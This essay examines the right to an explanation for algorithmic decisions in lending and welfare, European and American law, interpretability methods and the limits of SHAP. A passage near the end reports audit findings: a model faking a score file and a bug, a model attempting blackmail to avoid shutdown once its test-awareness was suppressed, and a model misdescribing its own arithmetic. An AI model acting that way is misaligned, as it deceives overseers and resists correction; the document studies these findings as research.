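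Neither London nor Durán and Formanek say how many cases are enough, how large an advantage a model must show, or how often to repeat the tests. London's standard is still much higher than a good score on data held back from training. To meet an equivalent standard, a bank could randomly assign loan applications to its old and new models and compare the losses two years later. It would also have to lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the new model would refuse, to see whether they repay. US FDA clearance alone does not show that a scan-reading network has passed the kind of trial London describes.

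## The view that people are owed reasons, however accurate the model

A model can pass every test London proposes and still be wrong about some people. If a lender's new model misjudges 5% of applicants and its old one misjudged 8%, the lender has good reason to switch. But an applicant the new model wrongly refuses can't use the 5% figure to show the lender made a mistake about her. She needs to know what counted against her. Even if the refusal was correct, she may need the same information to decide what to change before she applies again. On this view, the lender owes her that information however accurate its model is.

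### Vredenburgh's argument

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Vredenburgh (2022) defends the duty to give people reasons. One of her examples is a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and secret, and teachers who lost their jobs because of its scores could find nobody to explain why.

Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To justify one, she has to show three things:

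1. The right protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat.
2. It protects that interest better than the alternatives do.
3. Its cost is tolerable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject it.

She calls the interest "informed self-advocacy", meaning that people need to be able to influence the rules, get mistakes and unfair treatment corrected, and adjust their behaviour to meet the rules. The interest is weighty where people can't realistically avoid an institution with power over them, such as a court, a welfare agency or a lender whose credit they need. A film recommendation service would not owe anyone an explanation on these grounds.

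The abilities require different explanations. To contest a decision, a person needs to know the relevant rule and the main reasons for having it. To plan, she needs to know the rule and something about causes, such as what generally helps people repay their loans.

Vredenburgh argues that evidence of a mistake is often not enough without an explanation. In one case Vredenburgh discusses, a series of employers rejected Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, for low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 after personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint without ever getting an explanation, but Vredenburgh points out that most applicants don't have a father who can do this. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score probably won't know that the employer used it to measure trustworthiness,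 or that it may measure trustworthiness badly.

The example shows that people need help as much as reasons, and Vredenburgh accepts this. She wants institutions to provide experts and advocates free of charge, like the caseworkers who once told welfare applicants in Indiana which document was missing. When the state tried to automate the process, applicants got notices citing "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call.

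To keep costs down, she asks only for a high-level description of the rules. An Australian welfare system, for example, looked for overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six appeared to earn A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they had correctly claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge their debts without a detailed account of their own cases.

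That rule was simple enough to describe exactly. For complex models, Vredenburgh would let institutions keep the model and explain it with simpler rules that are roughly true. But she also says that false explanations are useless or harmful, so her claim that explanations place little burden on institutions depends on how faithful the simpler rules are. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, consider post-hoc explanations of very little value to lawmakers who want transparency. They would rather lawmakers decide openly whether interpretable models are worth a possible loss of accuracy.

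Vredenburgh is stricter about high-stakes decisions that impose harm or withhold something people are entitled to. She would rule out an opaque procedure for these decisions if the people affected have no opportunity to understand how to meet its rules. In her view, a court could not use such a procedure to set punishments, even if it were very accurate. When institutions hand out benefits, she allows more abstract explanations, as long as competitors have an equal chance to understand the criteria.

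Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that anyone can extract the morally important kind of explanation from automated systems, and recommends judging those systems by their outcomes. Outcome tests can find patterns that no single applicant could see, but they can miss differences in treatment. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their protected group, such as race or sex. The lender accepts both, although its model penalises one more heavily for her debts. Comparing the two outcomes would reveal no problem, but the heavier penalty might cause the lender to refuse another applicant from her group with slightly larger debts.

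### Knowing a rule and justifying it

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) separates two problems that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if people can't follow its rules, and nonintuitive if they can follow the rules but can't see why they make sense. A better explanation method may solve the first problem without helping with the second.

Suppose the bank in the invented loan example published its model's rule that a blank telephone field lowers an applicant's estimated risk. Everyone could understand the rule, but nobody could tell from it whether it was fair or sensible. According to Selbst and Barocas, people usually fill this gap with intuition. They accept that missed payments should count against a borrower because they can easily imagine why. Intuition is a poor guide here, since institutions often value machine learning because it finds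 patterns people would not expect.

Selbst and Barocas therefore want explanations of how developers built the model as well as of the model itself. The most useful fact about the telephone field is that branch staff used to skip it for customers they already knew. The 500 trees don't contain that fact, and a points table wouldn't either. This is a problem for the view that a readable model is enough to meet the duty to give reasons. Bank validators may review such facts when they judge conceptual soundness, but refused applicants don't normally see their reports.

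### What American lenders must disclose

American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since long before modern machine learning. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough.

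Under the regulation, a lender must give the main factors behind a decision but need not explain how the model works. The official commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it lets a lender write "length of residence" without explaining how or why residence counted against the applicant. One of several ways it offers to choose the reasons is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. If she got 5 points for payment history against their average of 25, and 12 for income against their 20, payment history comes first because that gap is larger. A model with 500 trees doesn't assign points to each factor this way, so the lender would need a method such as SHAP to divide the score among the factors.

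The commentary on Regulation B reflects Selbst and Barocas's distinction. It requires lenders to disclose their actual reasons even if applicants can't see how those reasons relate to creditworthiness. An applicant learns which factor mattered but has no right under the regulation to a justification, a human review or an appeal. A separate law lets her dispute errors in her credit report.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if they then cannot give specific and accurate reasons. It added that lenders who use post-hoc explanations must be able to check that those explanations are accurate, which may be impossible for some opaque models. In 2023 it warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from a standard checklist if it is not the real one.

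The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so the two circulars may no longer represent its policy. But the circulars only interpreted the regulation, so the duty to give specific reasons does not depend on them.

### Three rights in European law

The GDPR gives people subject to solely automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. According to the Austrian court hearing her case, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy.

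Dun & Bradstreet could not avoid the duty by pointing out that the phone company made the final decision. In an earlier case, the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* explains.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value it gave each factor and the ranges that received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores covering a year so that she could check the answer. The CJEU held instead that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be a sufficiently concise and intelligible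 explanation. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

The ruling requires an account that helps the customer contest the decision, not disclosure of the model's workings. But the account must describe what was "actually applied", so a plausible story that does not match the model's computation would fail. The company therefore needs evidence of what its model did, even if the customer never sees it. The Court added that complexity does not excuse a failure to explain.

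Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* creates a second right, against whoever uses a high-risk system. People can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations, notes that the Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes using the system's output. It does not require an explanation of the system's workings or a review of the decision.

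Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. For uses such as credit scoring, though, it delayed only the first three sections of Chapter III, until 2 December 2027, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a guide to the changes by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns against assuming that all the rules were postponed.

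A lender could still argue that the right has little force before December 2027, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in a postponed section. It could also cite an amended provision that exempts systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether courts will accept these arguments. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026), the separate duty to inform people about the use of high-risk systems has a grace period. Someone may therefore have a right to an explanation without knowing that an AI system was involved.

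The new consumer credit rules close part of that gap for borrowers. They apply from 20 November 2026 through national laws, and cover most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages. A lender that refuses an application must say if it used automated processing, and tell the applicant that she can ask for a human assessment. She can then get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the automated processing, put her own case, and request a review of the decision. These rights arise whenever an assessment "involves" automated processing, so a lender cannot avoid them by having an employee approve each refusal. Of the three European rights, the borrower's does the most to help people contest a decision, but it doesn't require lenders to disclose the model's workings either.

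### The Houston teachers and Eric Loomis

American courts have also considered secret models under the constitutional right to due process. In 2017, a federal court in Texas heard a case about teachers in Houston. Their school district used a private company's software to score them on their students' test results and could dismiss those with low scores. The company kept its method secret, and the district did not check the scores itself. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with more access to the code than any teacher had.

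The judge refused to dismiss the teachers' due process claim because they had no meaningful way to check that the software had calculated their scores correctly. He reasoned that a public agency should stop using a secret algorithm for such decisions if it could not use it fairly, but he did not order the company to reveal its trade secrets. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

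A year earlier, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had reached a very different result in *State v. Loomis*. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after considering a high-risk score from COMPAS. Loomis objected that he could not challenge a score whose method was secret. The court upheld his sentence because he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and because the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It ruled that a score must not determine a sentence. It also required that judges be warned, among other things, that the method is secret and that studies have raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders.

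The Houston ruling requires a way to verify the calculation. *Loomis* doesn't require disclosure of the workings or the main factors, and allows a defendant to contest only the inputs and the weight the judge gives the score. The results differ partly because a Houston teacher could lose her job over a score, whereas the Wisconsin court forbade judges to let a score decide the sentence. That distinction is weaker in practice, because a judge who can't tell what drove a score will struggle to decide how much weight it deserves, even with a written warning. Deeks (2019) argues that sentencing judges have incentives to demand explanations, including the need to give reasons for a sentence and the risk of reversal on appeal.

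Both cases concern secrecy, so they are less relevant to models too large for anyone to follow even with full access. An expert with the code and data could rerun the 500 trees and confirm that a score of 612 was calculated correctly. That might satisfy the Houston judge's concern about miscalculation, but the expert would still not know why the trees produced that number.

### Counterfactuals and human review

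A bank may be able to meet its duty without inspecting its model. It can find counterfactuals by running the model on altered applications, and the CJEU has indicated that this kind of information may be enough. A counterfactual such as "You would have got the loan if you had no arrears" is short and accurate, and the applicant can act on it.

Now suppose the bank tells the applicant that she would have got the loan if she had left the telephone field blank. This is just as accurate, and its absurdity gives her good grounds to complain. But if the bank said that three more years at her address would have got her the loan, she might accept it, although the pattern behind it could be equally accidental. To challenge it, she would need to know why the bank uses the rule, and the bank can't tell her unless someone has investigated.

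Human review works better as a way to correct mistakes. An employee who reads the whole application afresh can overturn a bad refusal and give her own reasons, without knowing anything about the model. But this helps only people who ask for a review, and only if the employee doesn't simply defer to the score. Her reasons are also little help to an applicant planning the next application, because it will go to the model, which may use different criteria. And the faulty rule stays in place for everyone else unless the bank traces the overturned refusals back to it.

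So the objection succeeds against a demand that applicants themselves inspect the model. It is less convincing as a reason for the bank not to inspect it, because the bank has to know that the reasons it gives are accurate and that its rules are defensible.

### Gaming and trade secrets

Institutions worry that people who know the rules will exploit them. If applicants learned that a blank telephone field helps, they would leave it blank, and the field would stop predicting anything. Vredenburgh proposes telling people what causes the outcome the institution wants. For example, applicants who follow advice to reduce their debts might become more likely to repay a loan as well as to get one.

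This is good advice, but it can conflict with the law. If the telephone field was a principal reason for a refusal, Regulation B requires the lender to say so, even though applicants can exploit the information. The lender would do better to remove an input that applicants can change so easily. Gaming is a stronger objection in fraud detection, where a detailed explanation could help a criminal avoid being caught next time.

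Trade secrets are easier to accommodate. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, a company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Confidential disclosure protects the company's investment better than publication would, and the person better than the warnings in *Loomis*, if the authority has staff who can understand the information.

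## The view that the internal workings of large models can be read

A lender that gives an applicant reasons for refusing a loan needs evidence that those reasons are the real ones. If the decision came from a large neural network, the most direct evidence would be the network's computation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out that computation from the network's weights and its activations, which are the numbers its units produce for a particular input. If they succeed, institutions may no longer have to choose between a readable model and a more accurate one.

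### Amodei's case

The best-known statement of this view is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. He points out that developers design how a model is trained, but not the mechanisms that training produces. When a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another or why it made a mistake. Developers therefore can't set firm limits on its errors, and Amodei says this keeps such models out of many high-stakes financial uses. He calls opacity "literally a legal blocker" in some fields, such as mortgage assessments, where the law requires explainable decisions.

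American law is less strict than this suggests. Regulation B requires a lender to give accurate reasons but not to explain how its model works, so a lender with good evidence for its reasons could use an opaque model. Amodei's point is stronger for a lender without such evidence, since methods for examining the model's internals might supply it.

Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal most of a model's faults before release. He would bet on having one within five to ten years, and says Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He doesn't want governments to mandate such scans yet, because it isn't clear what a law should require. He also has a commercial interest in the idea, and says Anthropic will try to gain an advantage in industries that value explanations.

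In one experiment he describes, a team planted a fault in a model and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Those teams knew there was something to find, whereas a validator usually doesn't know whether there is.

### From neurons to features

Early researchers studying networks that classify images found neurons that responded to wheels and others that responded to cars, and could see how the wheel neurons fed into the car neurons. Language models were harder to interpret because, Amodei reports, most of their neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across many neurons.

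Suppose two neurons represent three concepts in a bank statement. Rent has the pattern (1, 0), salary has (0, 1) and gambling has (0.6, 0.8). If the neurons' activations are 3 and 4, the statement might contain three units of rent and four of salary, or five units of gambling and nothing else. A validator can't tell which by reading either neuron alone.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a short list of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Its first half, the encoder, takes the activations x and calculates a strength f for each of perhaps millions of features, most of which are zero. Its second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's pattern by its strength and adds the results to produce a copy, x̂. Training minimises

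‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + ... + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the copy is from the original. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to the total feature strength. A higher λ gives shorter lists but less accurate copies.

In the bank example, both accounts reproduce the activations exactly, but the penalty is 7λ for rent and salary and 5λ for gambling. The penalty therefore favours the gambling account, even if the applicant has a salary, pays rent and doesn't gamble. Researchers assume that few concepts are active at once, and that the account with the smallest penalty is therefore usually the right one.

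Researchers then label each feature by reading the text passages that activate it most, often with another AI system's help. Amodei says Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. One represented music genres that express discontent. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

### Tracing an answer through the network

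A list of features shows what a network represents, but not how it gets from a prompt to an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, map the route with an attribution graph. They replace the autoencoder with a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, which learns to imitate what the model's layers of neurons do to their inputs. Its training also balances reconstruction error against a sparsity penalty. They build a graph for one prompt in six steps:

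1. They run the model and record which features are active on each token, meaning each word or part of a word.
2. Wherever the features fail to reproduce the model's real activations, they add an "error node" to make up the difference.
3. They draw an arrow from each feature to every later one it affects. The arrow's size is the first feature's strength times the weight of the connection.
4. They remove the features and arrows that contribute little to the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
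5. They group features with similar meanings by hand.
6. They suppress or strengthen a group in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step matters most because the graph describes an imitation of the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. In one example, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model's answer changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that it used the intermediate step.

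### A diagnosis and a sum

One of the medical prompts described a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant. She had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked which other symptom a doctor should check for, Haiku named visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

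The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it were active inside the model. Pregnancy contributed most to their activation, followed by blood pressure. The preeclampsia features promoted the model's two most likely answers, visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Other active features represented disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

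A doctor could learn that the pregnancy mattered without looking inside the model, by deleting it from the prompt and seeing the answer change. With the graph, she can also see that it mattered because it pointed towards preeclampsia, and judge whether that reasoning is medically sound.

Lindsey and colleagues call this a simple "textbook" case and warn against using such tools to justify trusting medical answers without a human expert. In a less clear example, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. Haiku sensibly suggested asking about chest pain, but its features for acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks, received only weak input from his symptoms. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was really comparing that diagnosis with heart failure. A hospital would probably want the most help with cases like his.

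In the second example, Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95, and the graph contained two parallel routes that together produced the answer. One estimated the answer's size and ended in features for "near 92". The other dealt only with the last digits, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got its answer. It described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add in a different way. The description is plausible but unfaithful, and nobody could have discovered this from the answer, which was correct. This is also a reason for caution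 about the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

The rule about 6 and 9 also appeared elsewhere, including in a table of costs and in an academic citation, where it helped predict the journal's year from its volume number. When the researchers swapped it for a rule about 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A validator who found a faulty mechanism in one kind of loan application might use the same approach to look for it in others.

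### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. Ameisen and colleagues report that its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, where zero would be a perfect copy.

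The explanation stops at the error nodes, because nobody can interpret them or trace their causes. In one test, a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to those words.

The graphs also don't explain attention, the component that selects which earlier words to draw on. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose "(B) 1945". The graph showed a feature that marked B as the right option, but not how the model had identified 1945 as the correct year. If a lender asked a language model to choose between "(A) approve" and "(B) refuse", the graph might likewise show that the model had marked one option as right, but not why.

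A graph that reproduces the right answer can still misrepresent how the model reached it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests cross-layer transcoders on a small artificial network whose computation is known. The transcoder sometimes replaced a multi-step chain with a sum of one-step connections, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

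A flattened graph, which links inputs directly to the output, could hide the step a regulator wants to see. Suppose a language model infers from a loan applicant's bank statements that she has recently divorced, and marks her down for it. American law forbids lenders to discriminate by marital status, but the graph would link individual payments directly to the refusal and leave out the divorce.

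Time is another limit. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained researcher usually has a clear overall picture within one to two hours, and checking it can take longer. At 90 minutes each, 10,000 loan applications would take 15,000 hours. A bank could examine only a sample until someone automates the work, which Amodei says Anthropic is trying to do. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, describes replications and extensions of the method by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

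### Reading concepts that never reach the output

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that requires fewer resources, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) call the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory about which of the brain's contents people can describe and reason with. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the comparison for general readers.

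For each layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activations there would change the activations at the final layer. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of (change at the final layer ÷ change at this layer)

J is a table of numbers, because every number in one layer's activation can affect every number in another's. To read a new activation, researchers multiply it by J and apply the model's usual last step, which turns an activation into a score for each token. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. This needs only one multiplication per layer before the last step, and no trained dictionary of features.

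In one test, the researchers prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In similar swaps on 50 two-step questions, the answer changed as predicted in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These results are encouraging for research, but a validator who relied on the lens would need to know why the other swaps failed.

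The lens does not show all of a model's processing. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the model's internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that routine processing can run without the concepts the lens displays, and they cannot predict which tasks will need those concepts. If a model had learned to mark down applicants with foreign-sounding names in this routine way, the lens might show nothing unusual.

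The researchers also used the lens to examine bad behaviour. Some examples came from the audit Anthropic carried out before releasing Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In one, the model had to improve a system's performance score, but edited the score file instead. As it wrote the false figures, the lens showed "manipulation". In another, the model failed to find a software bug and inserted a fake one. The lens showed "fake" before the model wrote any such word. An earlier example came from the Opus 4.5 system card, which reports the model's capabilities and safety tests. The model left fabricated search results out of its reply without comment, and the lens showed "fake" and "injection", which suggests that the model had classed the results as an attempt to manipulate it.

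In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues placed Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the patterns for those and related words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7%. Its clean record had depended partly on internal signs that the situation was a test. Good performance in a simulated test might therefore not be enough, though a trial that measures real patients' outcomes would avoid this problem.

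Anthropic is reporting on its own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but that is much less than an independent audit. Neither Lindsey's team nor Gurnee's tested the models on cases from real patients or loan applicants, so hospitals and banks have to extrapolate from textbook cases, puzzles and staged scenarios.

### Three sceptical arguments

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported tests of whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of message absent from the detectors' training data. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's raw activations, did better than detectors built from the autoencoder's features. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

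This result is serious because many people had hoped features would be more useful than raw activations for this sort of task. But someone has to decide what a probe should look for and collect labelled examples of it. Lindsey and colleagues accept that a probe may be the simpler tool once a researcher has a hypothesis, but argue that forming the hypothesis is often harder. The validator with the telephone field also had difficulty forming a hypothesis, so a tool that led her to suspect the field would be valuable even if it were a poor detector.

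Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, argued in May 2025 that interpretability would not be a highly reliable way to find deception in advanced models. The tools make errors, and researchers can't show that they have found everything important. He still wanted developers to use the tools as one safeguard among several because tests of behaviour can fail too, a point the blackmail experiment supports.

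Anthropic's researchers don't really dispute Nanda's main point. Lindsey and colleagues say their method has a very significant chance of missing a dangerous computation, so finding nothing should make people only slightly more confident in a model. Nanda's argument is therefore more of a problem for Amodei's 2027 goal than for the published research. The Jacobian lens is progress towards that goal, but Gurnee and colleagues call it an imperfect tool and do not claim that all misaligned reasoning passes through what it can read.

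Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a broader criticism in the same month, arguing that more than a decade of mechanistic research had produced little of practical use. They also argued that a system with so many interacting parts may have no explanation short enough for a person to understand. They preferred to study patterns across a whole network instead of building up from neurons and circuits.

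The evidence from Haiku partly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott. Lindsey and colleagues report "massive complexity" behind even simple answers, and doubt that anything smaller than an enormous graph could describe a model's mechanisms faithfully. But an institution rarely needs a complete description. A bank may only want to know whether its model infers marital status and uses it, and a partial account can sometimes settle that. The field that Hendrycks and Hiscott criticised has also moved towards their preferred approach, since the Jacobian lens reads patterns across whole layers without trying to trace every circuit.

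### What a validator could conclude today

These methods are not yet relevant to most credit models. The banks in the ECB's workshops mainly scored credit with decision trees, which have no neurons to decompose. Tabular foundation models have neurons, but researchers still understand little about them.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to read applicants' statements and recommend refusals, and its validator can get the model's weights, which many vendors withhold. She finds that features for gambling contribute to one refusal, and when she suppresses them, the recommendation changes to approval. This is good evidence that those features affected the original recommendation. If the same thing happens on several hundred varied statements, she can reasonably expect it on similar ones.

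She should still check what the features represent. Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes when they labelled features for simple addition from text examples alone, and a feature labelled "gambling" might also respond to payments at bars or corner shops. She could also delete the gambling payments from the statements and run the model again, which would be a useful and easy second test. Internal methods are more useful for things she can't delete, such as an inference about divorce that the model draws from dozens of small payments.

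A refusal notice must give the principal reasons, but she couldn't conclude that gambling was the main reason for the refusal. Part of the computation is missing from the graph, and a larger reason might be in that part. She also couldn't certify that the model ignores marital status just because she found no sign of it.

The size of that last problem depends on how often her method detects an existing bias. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the model uses marital status, and her method would detect such use 25% of the time, with no false alarms. If she finds nothing, the chance falls only to 0.075 / (0.075 + 0.9), or 7.7%. If her method detected such use 95% of the time, the chance would fall to about 0.6%.

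Nobody has measured that detection rate for a lending model. A bank or its supervisor could estimate it by extending the experiment Amodei describes. It would plant known biases in some copies of the model, leave others unchanged, and count how many biases an independent team finds and how many false alarms the team raises. Planted biases may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training, so the estimate would probably be too high.

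## Do explanation methods report what the model did?

A bank that can't read its model's internals can still run SHAP on its outputs. In the invented loan model, SHAP attributed 20 points to the refused applicant's arrears and 10 to her low income by comparing her with someone who had neither problem. If the bank instead compares her with people who are in arrears but not on low incomes, low income becomes the main reason for her score, even though the model, the applicant and her 40% risk haven't changed.

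### One applicant, two main reasons

The model predicts a 25% risk for someone with arrears alone, so the contributions are now:

| Order | Arrears | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Arrears first | 25 − 25 = 0 | 40 − 25 = 15 |
| Low income first | 40 − 40 = 0 | 40 − 25 = 15 |
| Average (SHAP share) | 0 | 15 |

Arrears get a share of zero because the comparison person has them too. The shares correctly add up to the gap between 25% and 40%. But if the applicant cleared her arrears, her risk would fall to 15% and she would get the loan, so a validator would be wrong to conclude from the zero that the model ignores arrears.

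The right comparison group depends on the question. The applicant may want to know why her risk is higher than that of a borrower with no problems. A manager who handles overdue loans may want to know why it is higher than that of other people in arrears. Neither the model nor Shapley's formula determines which comparison to use.

Analysts often compare an applicant with a sample of the training data, so the result depends on who is in the sample. Suppose a fraction p of the sample has arrears but not low income, and the rest have neither. The share for arrears is 20 × (1 − p) and the share for low income is 10 + 5p. At p = 0.4 both are 12 points, and above that, low income has the larger share. A bank could therefore change the main reason in its refusal letters by drawing the sample from a different branch.

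In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) show the same effect on artificial data with two population groups. They explained one person's result twice, comparing her first with her own group and then with everyone. Almost all the credit moved from one input to the other.

### What the shares can't show

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the trouble goes beyond unusual comparison groups for any attribution method that has completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the shares add up to the gap between the prediction and the comparison group's average. Linearity means that if the inputs do not interact, each gets the share it would get alone. Both properties hold for SHAP and for integrated gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up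 the output's sensitivity to each input on the way from a comparison case to the real one.

Suppose a model's only input is debt, and it predicts a 40% risk for an applicant who owes £20,000 and an average risk of 10% for the comparison group. Debt must get the full 30-point difference as its share because it is the only input. Its share would be the same whether another £1,000 of debt raised the applicant's predicted risk to 42% or lowered it to 38%. A positive share therefore doesn't establish that more debt raises the predicted risk.

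Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can happen at any case and for any input. Take two ways in which the output might respond to a small change, such as rising or falling. If the class of possible models is rich enough, it contains one model of each kind with identical shares. They express the consequence as

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is a validator's lowest success rate on any model in which risk rises, and specificity is her lowest on any model in which risk falls. If her reading of the shares is right at least 80% of the time for every model in which risk rises, it is right at most 20% of the time for some model in which risk falls, a trade-off she could also get by guessing.

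The proof assumes that the input takes many values, that the comparison group includes cases very different from the applicant, and that the models are highly flexible. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. The bank's 500 trees fall outside the exact statement of the theorem because their output changes in steps. The theorem also concerns worst-case models, which training might rarely produce.

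Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained networks too. They used eight datasets, five of tables (one on credit approval) and three of images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained 20 test cases. They then checked whether the shares could be used to tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that input. They found the true answers by changing the input in small steps and rerunning the network. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change, sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

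The results matter because people read the shares this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded that entry criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the trials' measure of patient survival. The loan model's zero for arrears shows why that conclusion doesn't follow from the Shapley values.

A validator can answer such questions by running the model repeatedly. Suppose she wants to know whether the output ever changes by at least ε when she moves one input by up to δ, and that the output can't change faster than a known rate L. With n random tries, her chance of detecting such a change is at least

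1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

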